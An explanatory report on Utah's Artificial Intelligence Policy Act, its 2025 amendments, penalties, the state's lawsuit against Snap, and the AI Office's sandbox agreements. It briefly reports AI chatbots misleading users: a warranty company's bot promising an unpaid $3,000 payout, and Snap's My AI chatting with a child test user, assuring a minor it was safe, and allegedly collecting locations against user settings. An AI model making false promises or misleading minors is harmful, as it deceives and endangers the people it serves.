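# Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 (SB 149)

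## What SB 149 did, where it came from and how it was received

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (the Act), passed as Senate Bill 149, is a Utah law governing how businesses and licensed professionals use generative AI. Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 13 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May. It was one of the earliest American attempts to regulate chatbots in ordinary commerce.

The final text, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), has three main parts. The first, on disclosure, requires licensed professionals to tell people up front that they are talking to an AI, while other businesses must do so only if asked. The second, on liability, bars businesses from blaming their AI as a defence to a consumer-protection charge. The third, which makes up most of the new text, creates an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside Utah's Department of Commerce.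 The Office runs a research programme called the "learning laboratory" and can sign temporary agreements that ease particular rules while a company tests an AI product.

The disclosure and liability rules apply only to generative AI, which the Act defines as a system trained on data that interacts with a person and produces unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. This definition covers a shop's chatbot built on a large language model, but not a telephone menu of recorded answers or software that scores loan applications without interacting with the applicant. The Office uses a much wider definition that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

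### Consumer law, licensing and chatbots

Each American state has its own statutes against deceiving customers. In Utah, the Division of Consumer Protection, part of the Department of Commerce, enforces them. The statutes prohibit practices such as holding fake "going out of business" sales, offering warranties that do not exist and selling repairs nobody needs. They are based on the assumption that a person, or an advertisement that a person wrote, does the deceiving. A chatbot that makes up a refund policy doesn't fit that assumption well, because nobody at the company wrote the false sentence. The customer also may not realise that the sales assistant is software.

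Under the Act, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement, committed the unlawful act or contributed to the violation. Byte Back, the law firm Husch Blackwell's blog, explained in March 2024 that a business is bound by the actions of the tool it chooses to deploy. That is the natural reading, but it may be slightly too strong, because Utah's list of specific deceptive practices covers a supplier who acts "knowingly or intentionally", and the Act did not change those words. A company whose chatbot invents a warranty cannot blame the chatbot, but the text leaves the courts to decide whether the company can still argue that it did not know about the invention.

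Occupational licensing, by contrast, bars people from practising certain occupations for pay, such as medicine and dentistry, without a licence. The Department of Commerce also oversees many of these licences. A person must meet set qualifications to get a licence and can lose it for bad conduct. A chatbot that talks a teenager through a panic attack is doing something close to therapy, but there is no person to examine or discipline. When the Office opened in July 2024, Margaret Woolley Busse, the department's executive director, asked which chatbot activities need a licence and what should protect the intimate things people type into chatbots, according to TechBuzz News (2024).

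The Act did not resolve her question. It requires practitioners of a regulated occupation (one for which the department requires a licence or state certification) to disclose their use of AI, and they must still meet the occupation's requirements when they use it. The Utah Legislature (2024) also made a small change that links the two bodies of law, adding "license" and "certification" to the list of credentials that a seller may not falsely claim to have. The Act left the harder licensing questions to the Office.

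### From task force to statute

Two Republicans, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss, sponsored the bill. TechBuzz News reported that in June 2023 they assembled a task force of legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academics and state officials, including Busse.

Their worries at that stage were broader than the eventual bill. Beal-Cvetko (2023), in *Utah lawmakers, tech leaders discuss potential regulation of artificial intelligence*, reported a panel at which Cullimore named users' privacy and AI-made disinformation as possible subjects for regulation. FOX 13 News' *Utah starts crafting policies to regulate artificial intelligence* also reported that Cullimore wanted the public to be able to tell AI-generated material from authentic material. Busse said that social media companies had sold user data more or less unchecked and that government had noticed too late.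 *The trust factor*, a 2026 KSL article, likewise traces Utah's AI policy to Busse's legal fights with TikTok, Meta and Snap. Busse was also concerned about speed, because a legislature passes a law and thinks the job is done, and then the technology changes.

SB 149 mostly addressed Busse's second concern. It has almost nothing on privacy and nothing on labelling pictures or news. MultiState's *Utah AI Policy Overview* (2024) lists other bills from the same session that covered some of these issues: SB 131 on synthetic media in political advertising, SB 66 on fake intimate images and HB 238 on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

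The sponsors presented the bill to their colleagues in a set of slides, *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2024). Their aims were to attract innovative companies, demonstrate "collaborative regulation" and protect consumers, on the principle that "We can't regulate what we don't understand". The slides include examples of how the law would apply. If a customer receives a text message from the outdoor retailer REI offering finance and asks whether a person sent it, the AI must answer honestly. A licensed mental health company that provides an AI tool to pupils at a public school must clearly disclose the AI. If an AI system generates advertisements with a celebrity's likeness that the law prohibits, the consultancy behind it cannot defend itself by blaming the AI.

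*Utah brings gen AI into consumer protection realm with bill passage*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Cullimore telling the House committee on 20 February that "government should have a light touch". At the same hearing, Busse argued for the laboratory, where a developer would get twelve months to test a product. If the product deceived a customer, the developer could work with regulators, compensate the customer and pay a reduced penalty. She argued that companies, especially small ones, would then innovate without fear.

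Utah had set up regulatory sandboxes before SB 149. A regulatory sandbox lets a business test a product on the market while the state suspends some of its rules. Utah Legislature's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2019) created one for financial products, inside the same Department of Commerce. According to Libertas Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Your State*, sandboxes for insurance and legal services followed in 2020. In 2021 the legislature created a general sandbox, which the Utah Office of Regulatory Relief administers and which also gives companies a year. The Utah Legislature (2022) then opened the general sandbox to financial and insurance products and repealed the Commerce department's own. SB 149 therefore restored, for AI, a kind of power the department had lost two years earlier. Jacey Skinner, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, drew the parallel for IAPP between SB 149 and the financial sandbox.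 She added that businesses were slow to join the financial sandbox at first, but that it later shaped the state's rules a good deal.

The bill hardly changed on its way through the legislature. The final version differs from the Utah Legislature's January text of *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* in two places. It adds a missing "and" to a list, and it includes the only committee amendment, in which the Utah State Senate (2024) corrected a wrong section number.

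Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the bill's official history, records that the Senate voted 26 to 0 for it on 13 February and the House 73 to 0 on 28 February, with a few members absent each time. The House passed the bill about six and a half minutes after opening its final reading.

The hearings were just as calm. Utah Legislature's *Minutes Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) lists supporters from the Salt Lake Chamber, the hospital system Intermountain Health and several technology companies, and no opponents. The same minutes record an objection from the Disability Law Center to the next bill, also Cullimore's, so the clerk was not simply leaving opponents out. Utah Legislature's *Minutes House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024) shows the same pattern. No one spoke at either hearing for a consumer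 group or an association of licensed professionals, the people the disclosure rules most concerned.

Two of the supporters were soon directly involved in what the bill set up. Dave Barney, chief executive of the mental health chatbot company ElizaChat, spoke at both hearings, and ElizaChat became the first applicant for regulatory relief. Zachary Boyd, a Brigham Young University professor who spoke in the House, was leading the Office by July, as KSL reported in *'Trust in technology'*. The unanimous support came from a fairly narrow group, though none of this is improper, since a state that wants to learn from companies has to talk to some of them.

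The legislature's analysts expected SB 149 to cost about $1.25 million over two fiscal years, mainly for the Office's staff and equipment up to its original repeal date of May 2025. They also guessed that around 70 companies might pay fines of $800 each (Utah Legislature, *Fiscal Note S.B. 149*, 2024).

### Crime and synthetic data

Two lesser provisions have attracted little comment. The Act added a section to Utah's criminal code under which a person may be guilty of an offence committed with the aid of generative AI, or an offence that the person intentionally prompts or otherwise causes the AI to commit. The "aid" half adds little to existing law, because someone who commits fraud with a chatbot has committed fraud anyway. The "prompts" half adds more, because it covers a person who starts an AI system and then argues that the AI, rather than any human, committed the forbidden act. The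 sponsors' slides described a test of whether the AI was under the person's direct or indirect control or influence, but those words are not in the statute.

The other provision amends the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents certain rights over personal data that companies hold on them. Those rights do not extend to "deidentified" data, meaning data that nobody can reasonably link to an individual. SB 149 counts synthetic data as deidentified. It defines synthetic data as data that is generated by algorithms or statistical models and contains no personal data. A bank might generate records of imaginary customers to train a fraud detector.

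This looks circular, because data with no personal data in it was never personal data, but it probably helps companies in practice. A company that relies on ordinary deidentification must publicly promise not to reidentify anyone and must bind recipients of the data by contract. On the face of the text, synthetic data qualifies without those steps. The condition that it contain no personal data is weak, because a generative model can reproduce real records from its training set and the Act provides no test for whether it has.

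### Reception and the "first in the nation" claim

Most of the published reaction in 2024 came from law firms writing for clients, which considered the Act manageable for companies. Taylor English's *Utah bill would add AI regulations to its consumer protection law* described "fairly low hurdles". Mayer Brown's *Utah Enacts AI-Focused Consumer Protection Bill* (2024) called the disclosure rules not particularly novel, and Byte Back described the bill as less far-reaching than those pending in other states. Health lawyers paid closer attention because many of their clients hold licences. Manatt's *Utah Enacts First AI Law* warned that a line in the terms of use would probably not satisfy the duty to disclose, but noted that individuals could not sue under the Act.

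Free-market advocates liked the law's restraint. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC, 2024), which drafts model bills for state legislators, praised Utah for easing burdens instead of regulating "algorithmic bias", and for holding those who use an AI model responsible instead of its original developer. It based a model act on SB 149. MultiState's *Beyond Deepfakes* called Utah's package of AI bills a middle ground that other states could follow.

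Many of these accounts called Utah the first state to pass some kind of AI law, but they described that first differently. *Utah Becomes First State To Enact AI-Centric Consumer Protection Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2024) called the Act the first consumer protection law centred on AI. Byte Back's *AI Legislation Update* (2024) called it the first private-sector AI bill of that year. Orrick's *Utah AI Laws Require Consumer-Facing Disclosures Starting May 1* (2024) used the phrase "one of the first". Five weeks after Cox signed the Act, *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), from the Connecticut business group CBIA, still described a bill in Connecticut as the country's first sweeping AI statute for private industry.

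The broad version of the claim is wrong. Illinois has required employers since 2020 to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews, and California passed a bot-disclosure law in 2018. The California law is narrow, as National Law Review's *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024) explains. It forbids using a bot to communicate with a Californian online only if the user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. A clear disclosure removes the liability.

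Utah's rule goes further than California's in requiring no intent to deceive and in covering telephone calls as well as websites. California's goes further in protecting voters and in covering crude scripted bots that fall outside Utah's definition of generative AI. Utah can fairly be credited with the first state law written around generative AI in everyday dealings between businesses and customers, which is notable but narrower than the headline claim.

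Colorado followed Utah into broad AI regulation about two months later, when its governor signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. The Colorado law focuses on a different problem, AI systems that make or heavily influence decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, schooling, insurance or health care. It therefore covers loan-scoring software, which Utah's disclosure rule does not. As signed, it requires both developers and the businesses that deploy such systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers must also assess a system's impact, notify the people it affects and offer a way to appeal against an adverse decision. Utah's Act contains none of these requirements. Colorado's disclosure rule is also stricter, since businesses must tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI, even if no one asks, unless it would be obvious. Colorado gave companies until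 February 2026 to prepare, compared with seven weeks in Utah.

Brandon Reilly, a partner at Manatt, told IAPP that Utah's simpler approach would have a "profound effect at the state level", because legislators elsewhere were looking for something that had passed. By February 2025, Senator Cullimore considered the disclosure rule too onerous for some small businesses and had a bill to narrow it, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses* (2025).

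## The disclosure rule and its 2025 rewrite

The rule that Cullimore set out to narrow was about two pages long. The Act placed it in section 13-2-12 of the Utah Code, among the provisions on the Consumer Protection Division, which enforces it. Ordinary businesses that used AI in connection with any statute the division enforces had to disclose it clearly and conspicuously if asked.

Professionals in regulated occupations had to disclose, without being asked, when a client was interacting with generative AI as part of the regulated service. They had to do this aloud at the start of a spoken exchange or by electronic message before a written one. *How the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*, a guide by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, found it unclear whether a doctor had to repeat the disclosure each time or make it only once per patient, whether the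 duty reached unlicensed colleagues acting for the doctor, and where the practice of medicine stops and record-keeping begins. The firm also saw no clear reason to treat generative AI differently from an MRI scanner. A fairly good reason is that patients could mistake generative AI for a person, but not a scanner. The firm's other complaints were fair, and the 2025 rewrite resolved few of them.

The professional duty covers only occupations that the Department of Commerce regulates. The law firm Benesch gives architects, construction contractors, dentists, engineers and nurses as examples. The duty doesn't cover lawyers, because the Utah Supreme Court governs admission to the bar, or insurers and banks, because separate state departments regulate them.

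### What SB 226 changed

The Utah Legislature passed Cullimore's bill, SB 226, as the *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025). On 7 May 2025, it repealed section 13-2-12 and replaced it with a new chapter.

The duty to answer now applies only when a customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is a human or an AI, and only in a consumer transaction. Under the Utah Code's *Definitions* (2025), that mostly means a sale, lease or other supply of goods or services for personal, family or household purposes. The definition excludes securities and insurance, so this rule does not require a chatbot selling car insurance to answer. The law firm Alston & Bird had read the 2024 version as covering dealings between businesses and with employees, but the new wording rules out that reading.

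Professionals now have to disclose up front only in a high-risk interaction. An exchange with generative AI is high-risk if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it involves collecting sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data;
- it provides personalised recommendations, advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, such as medical or legal advice;
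- it belongs to a further category that the division has added by rule.

Published summaries often put "and" between the first two conditions, where the statute has "or". Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) and Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) both make this error. Their wording would exempt from the rule a bot that collects a patient's symptoms but gives no advice, which is high-risk under the statute.

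The duty to disclose AI use up front falls only on people providing services in a regulated occupation. KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* mistakenly applied it to any chatbot giving legal, financial or medical advice. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about divorce does not trigger the duty, and neither does a law firm's own chatbot, even though legal advice is on the high-risk list.

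SB 226 also added a safe harbour, which protects a business from enforcement action if its AI clearly and conspicuously discloses, at the outset of the interaction and throughout it, that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. Gluck's chart has "or" instead of "and" between the outset and throughout, but a company that gave notice only at the start would not qualify for the safe harbour.

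The statute doesn't specify what "throughout" requires. A permanent label above a chat window would presumably qualify. The requirement is harder to apply to a telephone agent, because a call has no place to show a label and repeating the notice every thirty seconds would annoy callers. SB 226 lets the division, in consultation with the Office, make rules on which forms of disclosure count.

According to Davis Polk, Cullimore's view is that the legislature narrowed the rule because the 2024 wording covered many businesses whose use of AI probably posed no significant harm. This is persuasive for the professional duty, since an architect whose chatbot gave out the office's opening hours might have had to announce the AI first, for no obvious benefit. It is less persuasive for the duty to answer a question, because answering truthfully takes a shop almost no effort. The stricter test spares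 businesses from guessing whether a stray remark counts as a question, but it also makes it easier for a chatbot to avoid answering.

According to Davis Polk, bills being considered at the time in Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois and Massachusetts would instead have required disclosure if a reasonable user might mistake a chatbot for a human. Unlike Utah's rule for ordinary businesses, that test protects people who never think to ask because they are fooled.

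The firm also judged in early 2025 that Utah's focus on innovation fit the Trump administration's AI policy up to then. It thought Utah's approach eased concerns about stifling a young industry, which had contributed to governors' vetoes of AI bills in California and Virginia.

### Blaming the chatbot

SB 226 kept the substance of the ban on blaming the AI. KSL's report describes a case that shows why a customer might need it. When Robert Brown's air conditioner broke, he asked his home warranty company for a cash payout and received a promise of $3,000. The money didn't come, and an employee told Brown that the company had been running an AI for about a week and that it was "miscommunicating to a lot of people". The company paid after KSL's reporter contacted it. Katie Hass, the division's director, told the station that "The chatbot did it" would not be an excuse for deceptive practices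 in Utah.

Under the 2024 Act, such a company could still argue that it did not know what the chatbot had promised. A separate bill, the Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), deleted the words "knowingly or intentionally" that this argument depended on. A false statement about a warranty can now be a deceptive practice even if nobody at the company knew about it. Judges must still consider whether the supplier meant to deceive when they set the size of a fine. This deletion may help a customer like Brown more than anything in SB 226.

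### Three chatbots under both versions

Suppose a shoe shop runs a sales chatbot built on a large language model. If a customer types, "Am I talking to a real person?", both versions of the rule require the shop to disclose the AI. If the customer instead types, "You're very quick for a Sunday night", the 2024 version left it unclear whether the shop had to disclose, because it applied when a person "asked or prompted". Since May 2025 the rule has required a clear and unambiguous request, so the shop doesn't have to disclose in response to that remark. Neither version requires disclosure to a customer who says nothing on the subject. The shop can avoid having to judge ambiguous remarks by labelling the chatbot as AI throughout the conversation and relying on the safe harbour.

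A clinic's appointment bot is a harder case. In 2024, the duty to disclose depended on whether booking a visit was part of providing medical care. McDermott Will & Emery found that boundary unclear, so a cautious clinic would have disclosed. Under the 2025 version, Davis Polk considers routine confirmations and reminders outside the rule, even if an AI writes them, because the definition of generative AI now covers only systems "designed to simulate human conversation".

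A bot that chats with patients to find them a slot meets that definition. The exchange is probably not high-risk if the bot only offers appointment times, but it becomes high-risk if the bot asks what is wrong and records the answer, because it is then collecting health data. Even then, the disclosure duty may not apply, because it still covers only exchanges "in the provision of regulated services", and it is unclear whether booking counts as medical care.

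The 2024 duty fell on "a person" who provided regulated services, and in Utah law "person" usually includes companies. The 2025 duty falls on "an individual". The change may just be tidier drafting, but the clinic might use it to argue that only its doctors and nurses owe the disclosure, and that none of them took part in the booking.

A licensed therapist who gives clients a chatbot to use between sessions had to disclose it before the first message under the 2024 rule, and still must under the 2025 rewrite. The exchange is high-risk on two grounds, since it collects health data and offers mental health advice.

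The disclosure duty depends on whether a licensed professional is providing the service. McDermott Will & Emery compared a company that uses AI to guide patients on where to seek care with a physician who uses similar AI to discuss symptoms. In 2024 the physician had to disclose the AI up front, while the company had to do so only if asked. SB 226 left that difference in place, although a separate 2025 law now sets disclosure rules for mental health chatbots.

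### Fines and private lawsuits

Under both versions, the division's director can impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. The division can also sue, and a judge can impose a fine of the same size, forbid the practice and make the business give up money it received through the violation. If the division wins a judgment or an injunction, the court must also award the division its legal and investigative costs. The $5,000 penalty applies only to someone who violates an administrative or court order. McDermott Will & Emery's guide mistakenly gives $5,000 as the maximum fine for failing to disclose.

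The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a therapist's practice held 200 chatbot conversations without the required disclosure, and each conversation counted as a violation, the maximum fine would be 200 × $2,500, or $500,000. The practice could argue that it made one mistake when it set up the chatbot and owes at most $2,500. The division could argue for counting conversations or clients. The legislature's analysts guessed that a typical fine would be $800, so they didn't expect the larger totals to be common.

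The 2025 rewrite may have raised the maximum penalty, because it makes every breach of the disclosure rule a violation of subsection 13-11-4(1), the general ban on deceptive practices in the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act. That statute has its own administrative fine of up to $2,500 per violation, and Alston & Bird reads the two sets of penalties as cumulative. On that reading, fines for the 200 conversations could reach $1 million, though a company would surely contest being fined twice for the same omission.

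The same cross-reference may let consumers sue. Benesch noted that they could not do so in 2024 because section 13-2-12 gave enforcement to the division alone. But consumers can sue over violations of the Consumer Sales Practices Act. Under the Utah Code's *Actions by consumer* (2025), they can ask a court to declare a practice unlawful and forbid it, and they can recover actual damages plus court costs if they suffer a loss.

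Davis Polk nevertheless wrote that the amended law provides no private right of action, which is true of the disclosure chapter taken alone. A company would add that the cross-reference sits in a section headed "Enforcement", which otherwise deals with the state's powers, and that a legislature wanting private lawsuits would have said so more plainly. A consumer would reply that a violation of subsection 13-11-4(1) is a violation of the Consumer Sales Practices Act, whose remedies are open to consumers, and that SB 226 expressly preserves other remedies under state law. The wording seems to favor the consumer, but a court would have to settle the question.

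Little money is likely to depend on the answer. Until 2025, a consumer who suffered any loss could recover at least $2,000, but the bill that removed "knowingly or intentionally" also removed that minimum. A consumer whose only complaint is that a chatbot failed to identify itself will struggle to prove any loss, though one who bought a useless product because a supposed human expert recommended it has a better case.

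Class actions for damages are further limited to practices that a division rule, a court judgment or a consent judgment binding the company had already identified as unlawful. But the court can make a losing company pay the consumer's lawyer, so a consumer might still be able to afford a suit that seeks only to stop the practice.

### What expires in 2027

The Act's repeal date, now July 2027, has never covered the disclosure rule. In the 2024 text, the Utah Legislature set a repeal date of 1 May 2025 for the Office's chapter, then numbered 70 and now 72. The disclosure rule, section 13-2-12, was in a different chapter and had no repeal date. Many accounts nevertheless imply that the whole Act will lapse in July 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* (2025), for example, describes the disclosure duties and then says that SB 332 keeps the Act's provisions in effect until that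 date.

SB 226 moved the repeal date for the Office's chapter to 1 July 2027. SB 332, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), made the same change and no others. Both bills allowed the extension to take effect as soon as the governor approved it, provided two-thirds of each house had voted in favour. The bills' ordinary effective date, 7 May, was six days after the chapter would have lapsed. The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025), in the version effective from 7 May 2025, lists the Office's chapter but not the disclosure rule.

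The disclosure rule depends on the Office's chapter only for its definition of "artificial intelligence technology", which its definition of generative AI builds on. If the legislature lets the Office's chapter lapse, businesses will still have to disclose their chatbots, but under a definition that refers to a repealed section.

The section numbers have also caused confusion. SB 226 numbered the new disclosure chapter 75, but it appears in the Utah Code as Chapter 77, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The duties are now in section 13-77-103 and the safe harbour in 13-77-104. The Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Modifications* (2026), which took effect on 6 May 2026, added Chapter 77 to the general list of chapters the division enforces and left the disclosure duties unchanged. The rule had been missing from that list for a year, but this probably mattered little because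 SB 226 itself had already authorised the division to enforce the rule.

### The Snap lawsuit

On 30 June 2025, less than eight weeks after the rewrite took effect, Utah sued Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025), gave the most prominence to Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges unconscionable business practices, deceptive business practices and violations of the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, but none of these three counts relies on the disclosure rule.

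The allegations help explain the choice. Investigators found that My AI kept chatting with a test user who claimed to be eight years old. The state also alleges that Snap launched the chatbot without adequate testing, used it to collect users' locations even when they had turned on the Ghost Mode setting, and did not properly disclose that it shared their conversations with OpenAI. A notice that My AI is a machine would not fix any of these problems. The deception count lists nine misrepresentations, none of which is that My AI passed itself off as human. The state does argue that children may not fully understand that a friendly chatbot isn't a person, but a label may not solve that problem.

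The ban on blaming the AI is closer to the state's case, although the state does not cite it in any of the three counts. Snap's chatbot, My AI, told a test account registered to a 15-year-old, "I'm safe to use", and the Utah Division of Consumer Protection treats that sentence as Snap's own assurance to its users. On the privacy count, the state notified Snap of the alleged violations on 22 May and sued after a month passed without a cure. The disclosure rule has no cure period, so the division can fine a business for its first violation.

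## The state AI office and its first agreements

The Act also lets Utah deal with an AI company before people use its product, through the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, rather than only afterward through a lawsuit like the one against Snap. The Office began work in May 2024 and opened to the public on 8 July under its director, Zach Boyd. According to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*, Governor Cox said at the launch that legislators could hold a special session if the Office's work showed a need for broader AI laws.

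The Office had five full-time staff in January 2026, according to the *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform. The staff run the learning laboratory and negotiate temporary agreements with companies, called mitigation agreements. The Office now calls these supervised trials its AI Sandbox.

### The learning agenda and the annual report

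The laboratory works from a "learning agenda", a short list of topics on which the Office thinks the technology is changing faster than the law. Boyd told Pluribus News early on that a typical agenda might take two to four months, because an industry will have moved on if a regulator takes a year and a half to make recommendations. The actual pace has been closer to one agenda a year. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work* lists mental health for 2024 and data provenance (how to tell authentic media from AI-made media) for 2025. The 2026 agenda has three topics: health care, liability for harm, and AI agents that book, buy or negotiate on someone's behalf. Both finished agendas contributed to a statute the following year. The mental health agenda contributed to the chatbot law, HB 452, and the data provenance agenda to HB 276, on deepfakes.

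Each year before 30 November, the Office must report to the Business and Labor Interim Committee, a group of legislators that meets between sessions. The report covers the agenda, the laboratory's findings, any agreements signed and any legislation the Office recommends. The 2024 report was a set of slides, mostly about mental health. The committee's *Minutes* (2025) show that Boyd presented the 2025 report on 16 September and that the committee then discussed AI and social media. Boyd appeared before the committee again on 15 September 2026.

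### How a company gets an agreement

The Office can relax a rule only if the head of the agency responsible for it also signs the agreement. In health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing (the Licensing Division). An agreement can suspend a rule, cap the fines for breaking it, or give the company a cure period, which is time to correct a violation before a penalty applies. It affects only state enforcement. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, patients can still sue for malpractice, and federal law still applies in full.

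To qualify, a company must pass five tests, which the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) restates with small changes from the 2024 Act. The company must show that:

- it has the expertise to develop, implement and use the AI responsibly, or to supervise its use;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the trial;
- the AI offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rule;
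- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks;
- the trial's scale, scope and duration are suitably limited in light of the risks.

The benefits test is lenient because it requires only "potential" benefits that "may" outweigh the risks. Much therefore depends on how closely the Office examines the application.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for health care products. After an informal conversation, the company sends a proposal of two to ten pages explaining the product and the relief it wants. The Office discusses the proposal with the company and brings in the relevant agencies. The company then writes a second proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, on how the product works, what could go wrong and how it would be rolled out. The Office's staff review it first, followed by outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public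 health experience, and the company may have to revise it.

Next, the Office tests the product. It prefers a working copy to a demonstration by the company, because its staff can then take their time and red-team the product (deliberately try to make it fail). The company also hands over its privacy policy, customer agreement and insurance or liability policy. If the product uses generative AI, the company must also supply the cases it used in its own red-teaming. The Office and the company then meet to settle the terms, and finally sign the agreement.

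A company does not need to have every safeguard working by then. The Office generally accepts a concrete commitment to add a safeguard later and will consider an explanation of why one would be infeasible or ineffective. This flexibility is reasonable for a young product, but it makes the checks after signing more important.

The signed agreement must specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the relief granted, any disclosures owed to consumers and the reports the Office will audit. The Office publishes the agreement and the long proposal without confidential material. Under the current process, the company then sends the Office data and meets with it every month. Each quarter, the company sends a fuller report and is expected to publish a public version, including how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI and how often humans disagree with each other. An annual report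 is due by the end of the eleventh month, about when the company must request any extension.

The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. If a company breaks the law or the agreement's terms, the Office can remove it immediately, and the company then faces the ordinary civil and criminal penalties.

### ElizaChat

The first agreement was with ElizaChat, whose chief executive had spoken in favour of SB 149 at both hearings. The company was building an app that schools could offer to teenage students for conversations about relationships, emotions and personal goals. This raised a legal problem because Utah requires a licence for "the practice of mental health therapy", and a conversation about a teenager's emotions can become therapy without anyone intending it.

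Under the agreement, ElizaChat remained subject to that rule and to consumer protection law. TechBuzz News (2024) reported on 2 December that the company would have 30 days to correct any instance in which the app inadvertently did what only a licensed therapist may do. Suppose a student mentions trouble sleeping, and over several evenings the app ends up treating her for depression. The state could otherwise pursue ElizaChat at once for unlicensed practice, but the agreement gives the company time to fix the app. The company must also connect the student with a licensed therapist and provide support to limit any harm.

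The company must have a separate protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* describes that escalation as immediate, so the 30 days give no extra time to respond to a student in danger. The pilot also requires parental consent, limits on topics and clear disclosure of the AI. The company was to start with trusted testers, including the Office's own staff, and expand gradually in participating school districts. The Office worked with the Utah State Board of Education on a contract meant to reassure districts that were nervous about going ahead.

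Little is public about what happened next. In Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, an interview from the Office's first year, Boyd said that ElizaChat was sharing data with the state and that the Office had found this educational. In January 2026 the Office's staff told the Supreme Court's committee that the company's reports focused on how well the guardrails worked and where they needed adjusting. But the Office's page on the pilot doesn't list the school districts, number of users, results or end date. Under the limits in force when ElizaChat signed, an agreement could last 12 months, or 24 with an extension. The page also doesn't say how often the app missed a student in crisis, which a parent would want to know when deciding whether to consent.

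### Dentacor

The second agreement, which Government Technology dates to May 2025, was with Dentacor and eased a rule more directly. Dentacor sends dental hygienists to homeless shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing. Rules on how dentists must supervise hygienists limit how many patients a mobile clinic like this can treat.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Dentacor* describes an agreement that let dental hygienists use an AI for 12 months to read X-rays and help diagnose specific conditions. The hygienist and the AI both had to confirm a diagnosis, and any disagreement went to a dentist. The agreement allowed only a limited set of procedures and required patients' informed consent and monthly reports.

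Requiring confirmation from both the hygienist and the AI guards well against mistakes that only one of them makes, but not against mistakes they share. If both overlook an abscess, there is no disagreement to send to the dentist. A hygienist who comes to trust the AI will also disagree with it less often. To find out how common shared mistakes are, a dentist would have to recheck some of the cases where the two agreed.

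### From the mental health study to HB 452

While it negotiated with ElizaChat, the Office also studied mental health chatbots in general by surveying licensed professionals, holding a listening tour and convening focus groups. In its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), it told legislators that about 5% of Utah's therapists reported harm to a client from AI. The figure doesn't show how many clients were harmed, but it suggests that the problem was real.

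The Office proposed protections for users, guidance for clinicians and a safe harbour for developers. It set out the guidance in a 54-page letter, and the other two proposals shaped HB 452, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2025. *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025) presented the law as proof that the Office's method works. The law is good evidence that the survey and consultation worked, but weaker evidence for mitigation agreements, because ElizaChat had signed one only a few months earlier and was still at the start of its rollout.

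HB 452 covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person might have with a licensed therapist. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025) sets out its main rules. A supplier may not sell or share what users type or their identifiable health information, with limited exceptions for certain research and for sharing with a health care provider when the user consents. The chatbot must label advertisements, and the supplier may not use a person's messages to choose or tailor them. The chatbot may still suggest seeing a therapist, even a particular one (Utah Legislature, 2025).

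The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI before the first use, again when a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. Unlike the general disclosure rule, this requirement applies whether or not a licensed professional is providing the service. The Consumer Protection Division can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, but users cannot sue under the law.

The safe harbour is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove. A supplier accused of violating the licensing laws can escape liability by showing that it wrote, filed and followed a suitable safety policy. As the Future of Privacy Forum noted, the policy must cover matters such as the role of licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, regular testing, and measures against discriminatory treatment. The Office had also suggested protection from certain negligence claims, but the enacted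 defence, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, applies only to actions under the licensing code.

When the Office opened, Busse asked which chatbot activities need a licence. HB 452 does not answer that question, but careful suppliers can avoid it by using the bill's defence. The defence is available to any supplier and offers more protection than the terms ElizaChat negotiated for itself, because it can defeat a licensing case altogether, while ElizaChat's terms delay a penalty by 30 days.

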